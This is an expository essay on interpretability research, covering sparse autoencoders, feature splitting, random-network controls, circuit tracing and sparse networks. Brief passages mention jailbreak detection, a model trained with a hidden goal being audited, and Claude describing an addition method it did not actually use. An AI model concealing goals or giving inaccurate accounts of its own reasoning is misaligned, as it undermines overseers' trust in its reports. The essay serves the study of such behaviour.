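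Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, explain that for anyone who accepts the superposition hypothesis, the natural next step is dictionary learning, the general method behind sparse autoencoders. Bruno Olshausen and David Field had already used a version of it in 1996 to explain why simple cells in the visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles. So the concept came before the tool, which came partly from a theory of the brain. Without the idea of superposition, someone with more recordings of single units would have had little reason to look for more directions than units.

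### What improved as the dictionaries grew

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time, and these accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the model's activations. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text.

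The most convincing example in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is a feature for errors in computer code. It responded to a misspelt variable name in three programming languages and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in English prose. When the researchers made it very active while the model read correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they pushed its activity strongly negative on faulty code, the model gave the answer that correct code would have produced. These interventions make the feature better evidence than a tuning curve, but they do not show how the model detects the errors.

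Larger dictionaries had more working features, but with diminishing returns. The share of "dead" features, which never became active in a sample of ten million word pieces, rose from 2 per cent in the smallest dictionary to 65 per cent in the largest. The largest dictionary was therefore 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working features. In the largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of the London boroughs, although the model could name all of them.

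Better engineering eliminated much of the waste. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4, and only 7 per cent were dead. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately and were more likely to contain a feature for something the researchers expected to find, such as whether a text was positive or negative.

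Gao and colleagues measured what the dictionary missed by replacing some of GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's version. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The same dictionary scored 98.2 per cent on an older measure, because that measure compares the increase in prediction error with the increase from deleting the activations altogether. For example, if a model's error is 2 normally, 12 with the activations deleted and 2.18 with the dictionary's version, the dictionary has prevented 98.2 per cent of the increase. But a model with an error of 2.18 may still need far less training than one with an error of 2.

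Better reconstruction does not always mean better understanding. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible state of the model. It would then reconstruct each state perfectly with one active feature, without explaining anything about the model.

### What feature splitting revealed

Larger dictionaries also showed that researchers had not defined "feature" well enough. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, which were more specific. This feature splitting may be harmless, like the extra streets on a larger map, but it means nobody can use a dictionary to count a model's features. Brain cell atlases had the same problem with cell types.

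Some splits produce misleading features. A dictionary might have one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Because training penalises activity, the dictionary learns to activate only the second feature for "short", even though the word also begins with S. Researchers call this feature absorption. A reader would not guess the exception from the first feature's label. The exception comes from the way the dictionary was trained and may have no counterpart in the language model.

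In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the features in the first one's dictionary. The second autoencoder broke down a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Hu and colleagues cite this work in warning that sparse autoencoders do not give a unique breakdown of a model's activity. Researchers had defined a feature as an interpretable direction, but had not said what makes a direction basic rather than a combination of others. They found this weakness by building larger dictionaries, much as neuroscientists had used large recordings to correct their ideas about how simple population activity is. Researchers could not work out which definition to use instead by building an even larger dictionary.

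### Comparisons with simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals in an earlier progress update. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tested whether the autoencoders' features helped detect harmful requests. They trained detectors on one set of requests, then tested them on other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. They expected a detector based on a few meaningful features to work well on new requests, because it would be less likely to pick up irrelevant details of the training examples.

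A linear probe, which gives a weight to each of the model's activations, was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector that used one dictionary feature could not fit the training examples. A detector that used about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations than on the original activations, which suggests that the dictionary had discarded relevant information.

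The features did help the team notice a flaw in its data, where harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting details such as a bracket at the end. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods can find such flaws too, and that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of standard detectors did not consistently improve performance. Smith and colleagues also cite other groups' disappointing results in steering models and making them forget information. They decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, though they still expected the method to help researchers explore puzzling behaviour.

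Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the harmful-request test did not measure how well the dictionary had broken down the model's activity. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce a better detector, because rules based on a few concepts do not necessarily work better on new cases. He was more interested in problems where researchers lack the examples needed to train a probe. In one experiment, a classifier that guessed people's occupations from their biographies had learned to rely on gender. He and his colleagues removed the features that seemed to be about gender, without needing examples that separated gender from occupation. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.

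His objection is fair, since a probe can detect harmful requests without showing how the model recognises them. DeepMind's result is therefore stronger evidence about usefulness than about understanding. It is still evidence against the idea that the dictionary had captured the model's own concepts. As Smith and colleagues say, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, or it may have one that the dictionary failed to find, and their experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

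### The dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found small areas of the fish whose signal rose and fell with the photographs. Scanners divide what they measure into thousands of small blocks, and the analysis tested each one separately, so a few appeared active by chance. Bennett and colleagues wanted scientists to correct for the number of tests they run.

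*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. The paper reviews evidence that many popular methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. For example, Thomas Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders extract apparently interpretable features from language models with random weights.

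A random network still receives real text, and different words produce different activations even after random processing, so these features are not pure chance. A feature that responds to the word "bridge" may therefore reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a simple control, which is to run the same analysis on many random copies of the network. If *k* out of *B* random copies do at least as well as the trained network, the estimated probability of getting such a result from a random network is

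*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

If 7 copies out of 100 do as well, *p* is 8/101, or about 0.08, which misses the usual standard of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer were the results statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 random copies. In a test of grammatical categories, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers gave better results than the random copies. In another model, probes recovered the latitude and longitude of named places, and the final layers gave clearly better results than the random ones, although much of this information was present before the network had done any processing. The control therefore helped to separate what the network had learned from what was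 already in its input.

Interpretability researchers can easily make a hundred copies of a model with random weights to use as controls. They therefore have less excuse for leaving out this control than neuroscientists, who have no way to make copies of a brain with random wiring.

A deeper problem, according to the paper, is that several explanations can fit the same network, as Méloux and colleagues had found. The paper gives a small example in which a better experiment helps. An input *X* is copied to units A and B, and the output is on if either unit is on. If a researcher switches off B, the output is still right, so she could conclude that A produces it. If she switches off A instead, the output is also right, and she could conclude that B produces it. But if she forces A on while *X* is off, the output comes on, which could not happen if only B mattered. Forcing B on while *X* is off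 likewise rules out the explanation that only A matters. In a large network, finding the interventions that separate rival explanations is still an open problem.

### Tests with known answers

Jonas and Kording wanted neuroscientists to test their methods on systems they already understood, and interpretability researchers have begun to do this. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) created artificial data from a known set of features, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of them.

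A dictionary can score well on the usual measure, how accurately it reconstructs activity, and still miss most features. Suppose activity comes from 100 features, but ten common ones account for 80 per cent of the variation. A dictionary that found only those ten would explain 80 per cent of the variation while missing the other 90 features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activity in ways that matter, but the result is a good reason not to treat accurate reconstruction as evidence that a dictionary has found the right features.

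In "MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark" (2025), Aaron Mueller and colleagues compared methods for finding where a model represents a particular step of a task. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's ordinary units. In the best method, researchers first state what the step should be, then train a program to find the directions that behave that way. This supports Marr's view that a theory of the task makes the mechanism easier to find. But the benchmark tests how well methods find a step that has already been specified, which gives such a method an advantage, and it does not show how well either approach discovers steps nobody has thought of.

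### Tracing how a model reaches its answer

Anthropic's circuit tracing is the best evidence that a scaled tool can reveal an unexpected algorithm. A feature in an ordinary sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one point. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced a tool whose features instead predict what the model's later processing steps will add. They could then graph which features influenced one another as the model answered a particular prompt, and test the graph by suppressing or changing features in the model.

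In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the answer at around 92, while another determined that it ended in 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, as children learn to do, although it had not used that method.

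Someone who started from the addition method taught in school would have looked for a carried digit and might have missed what the model did. The case therefore supports putting tools first, though the researchers could interpret the features only because they knew what addition requires. Evidence from inside the network also overturned their hypothesis about how the model wrote rhyming verse. They had set out to show that it did not plan ahead, but found features for possible rhyming words active before it began the line.

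But Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Even in those cases, a graph captured only part of the model's computation. It did not show how the model chose which earlier words to use, and interpreting it could take hours for a prompt of a few dozen words.

The advance came mainly from the new idea that features should describe steps in a computation instead of states. It probably also needed a large dictionary, but a bigger dictionary was not the cause, since this one had 30 million features, slightly fewer than the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet.

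### Building networks that are easier to explain

Leo Gao, who had worked on the GPT-4 dictionary, and other OpenAI researchers later tried changing the network instead of the tool. In "Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" (2025), they trained small language models with most of the weights forced to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They then removed everything not needed for a particular task.

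In one task, the model had to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to describe in words. It detects a quotation mark and whether it is single or double, then copies that information to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. This meets a demanding standard of understanding, because the researchers could state the algorithm and identify the units and connections that carry it out.

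However, the explanation applies to a model built to be explainable, and such models are less capable than ordinary ones of the same size. Making them larger improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Leading commercial models are thousands of times larger. In this case, a new idea made explanation possible, and scale now limits which models it can explain.

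In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues described a shared workspace in language models, made up of representations the models can put into words. The idea resembles global workspace theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene and others, in which people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. If the resemblance holds up, a concept from research on the mind may help researchers decide what to look for in a network's activity.

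### Where researchers now place their bets

By July 2026, researchers still could not explain most of what language models do, and Keller and Eisenmann judged that current methods were far from making this possible. Researchers disagree about what to try next, partly because they disagree about what is limiting progress.

Smith and colleagues favour a pragmatic approach. They doubt that a model contains a single set of "true concepts" to discover, and they want researchers to choose a useful task and compare any new tool with the best simple method. An imperfect picture of a model might still be enough to find out why it behaves strangely or whether it is deceiving its users. This approach guards against impressive tools that achieve little, but a simple detector can win the comparison without improving anyone's understanding of how the model works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*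 is sympathetic to pragmatism but warns that a test of usefulness also needs proper controls.

Other researchers still want to reverse-engineer networks completely. They see the quotation-mark circuit as evidence that full explanations exist for at least some models, and they blame the poor results from sparse autoencoders on the tool rather than the goal. They could be right, since nobody has shown that ordinary large models lack such explanations, but they have not yet fully explained a complicated ability in a commercial model.

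A third group looks for laws of training instead of explanations of finished networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that researchers can already see everything about how a network learns, and that the obstacle is its complexity. They propose a "learning mechanics", modelled on physics, that would predict broad quantities such as a network's overall performance. As evidence that this is possible, they cite simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly and patterns that recur across very different networks.

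A network's error often falls as a power of the computing used to train it. If the error is proportional to *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, where *C* is the amount of computing, then ten times as much computing multiplies the error by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89. An engineer can use such a law to plan a larger model without knowing anything about its features, but the law does not explain how the model adds two numbers. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to work alongside interpretability, as physics does with biology, and to give it firmer foundations. A theory that predicted which features training produces would help with feature splitting, but at present this is a hope.

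Automation is one way to overcome the shortage of labour. Templeton and colleagues have already used one language model to judge whether another model's features matched their descriptions. If 1,000 AI agents each took a minute per feature, they could examine ten million features in a week. More capable agents could also design experiments and pursue their own hypotheses. In 2025 Anthropic tested agents on a model it had trained to have a hidden goal. A single agent identified the goal in about 13 per cent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent.

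Automated researchers would still need a good way to tell whether an explanation is right. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responds at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated scoring method gave a high mark to the explanation that the feature responds to "stop", because the method didn't penalise overly broad explanations enough. If 5 per cent of the labels for ten million features were too broad, the dictionary would contain half a million mistakes.
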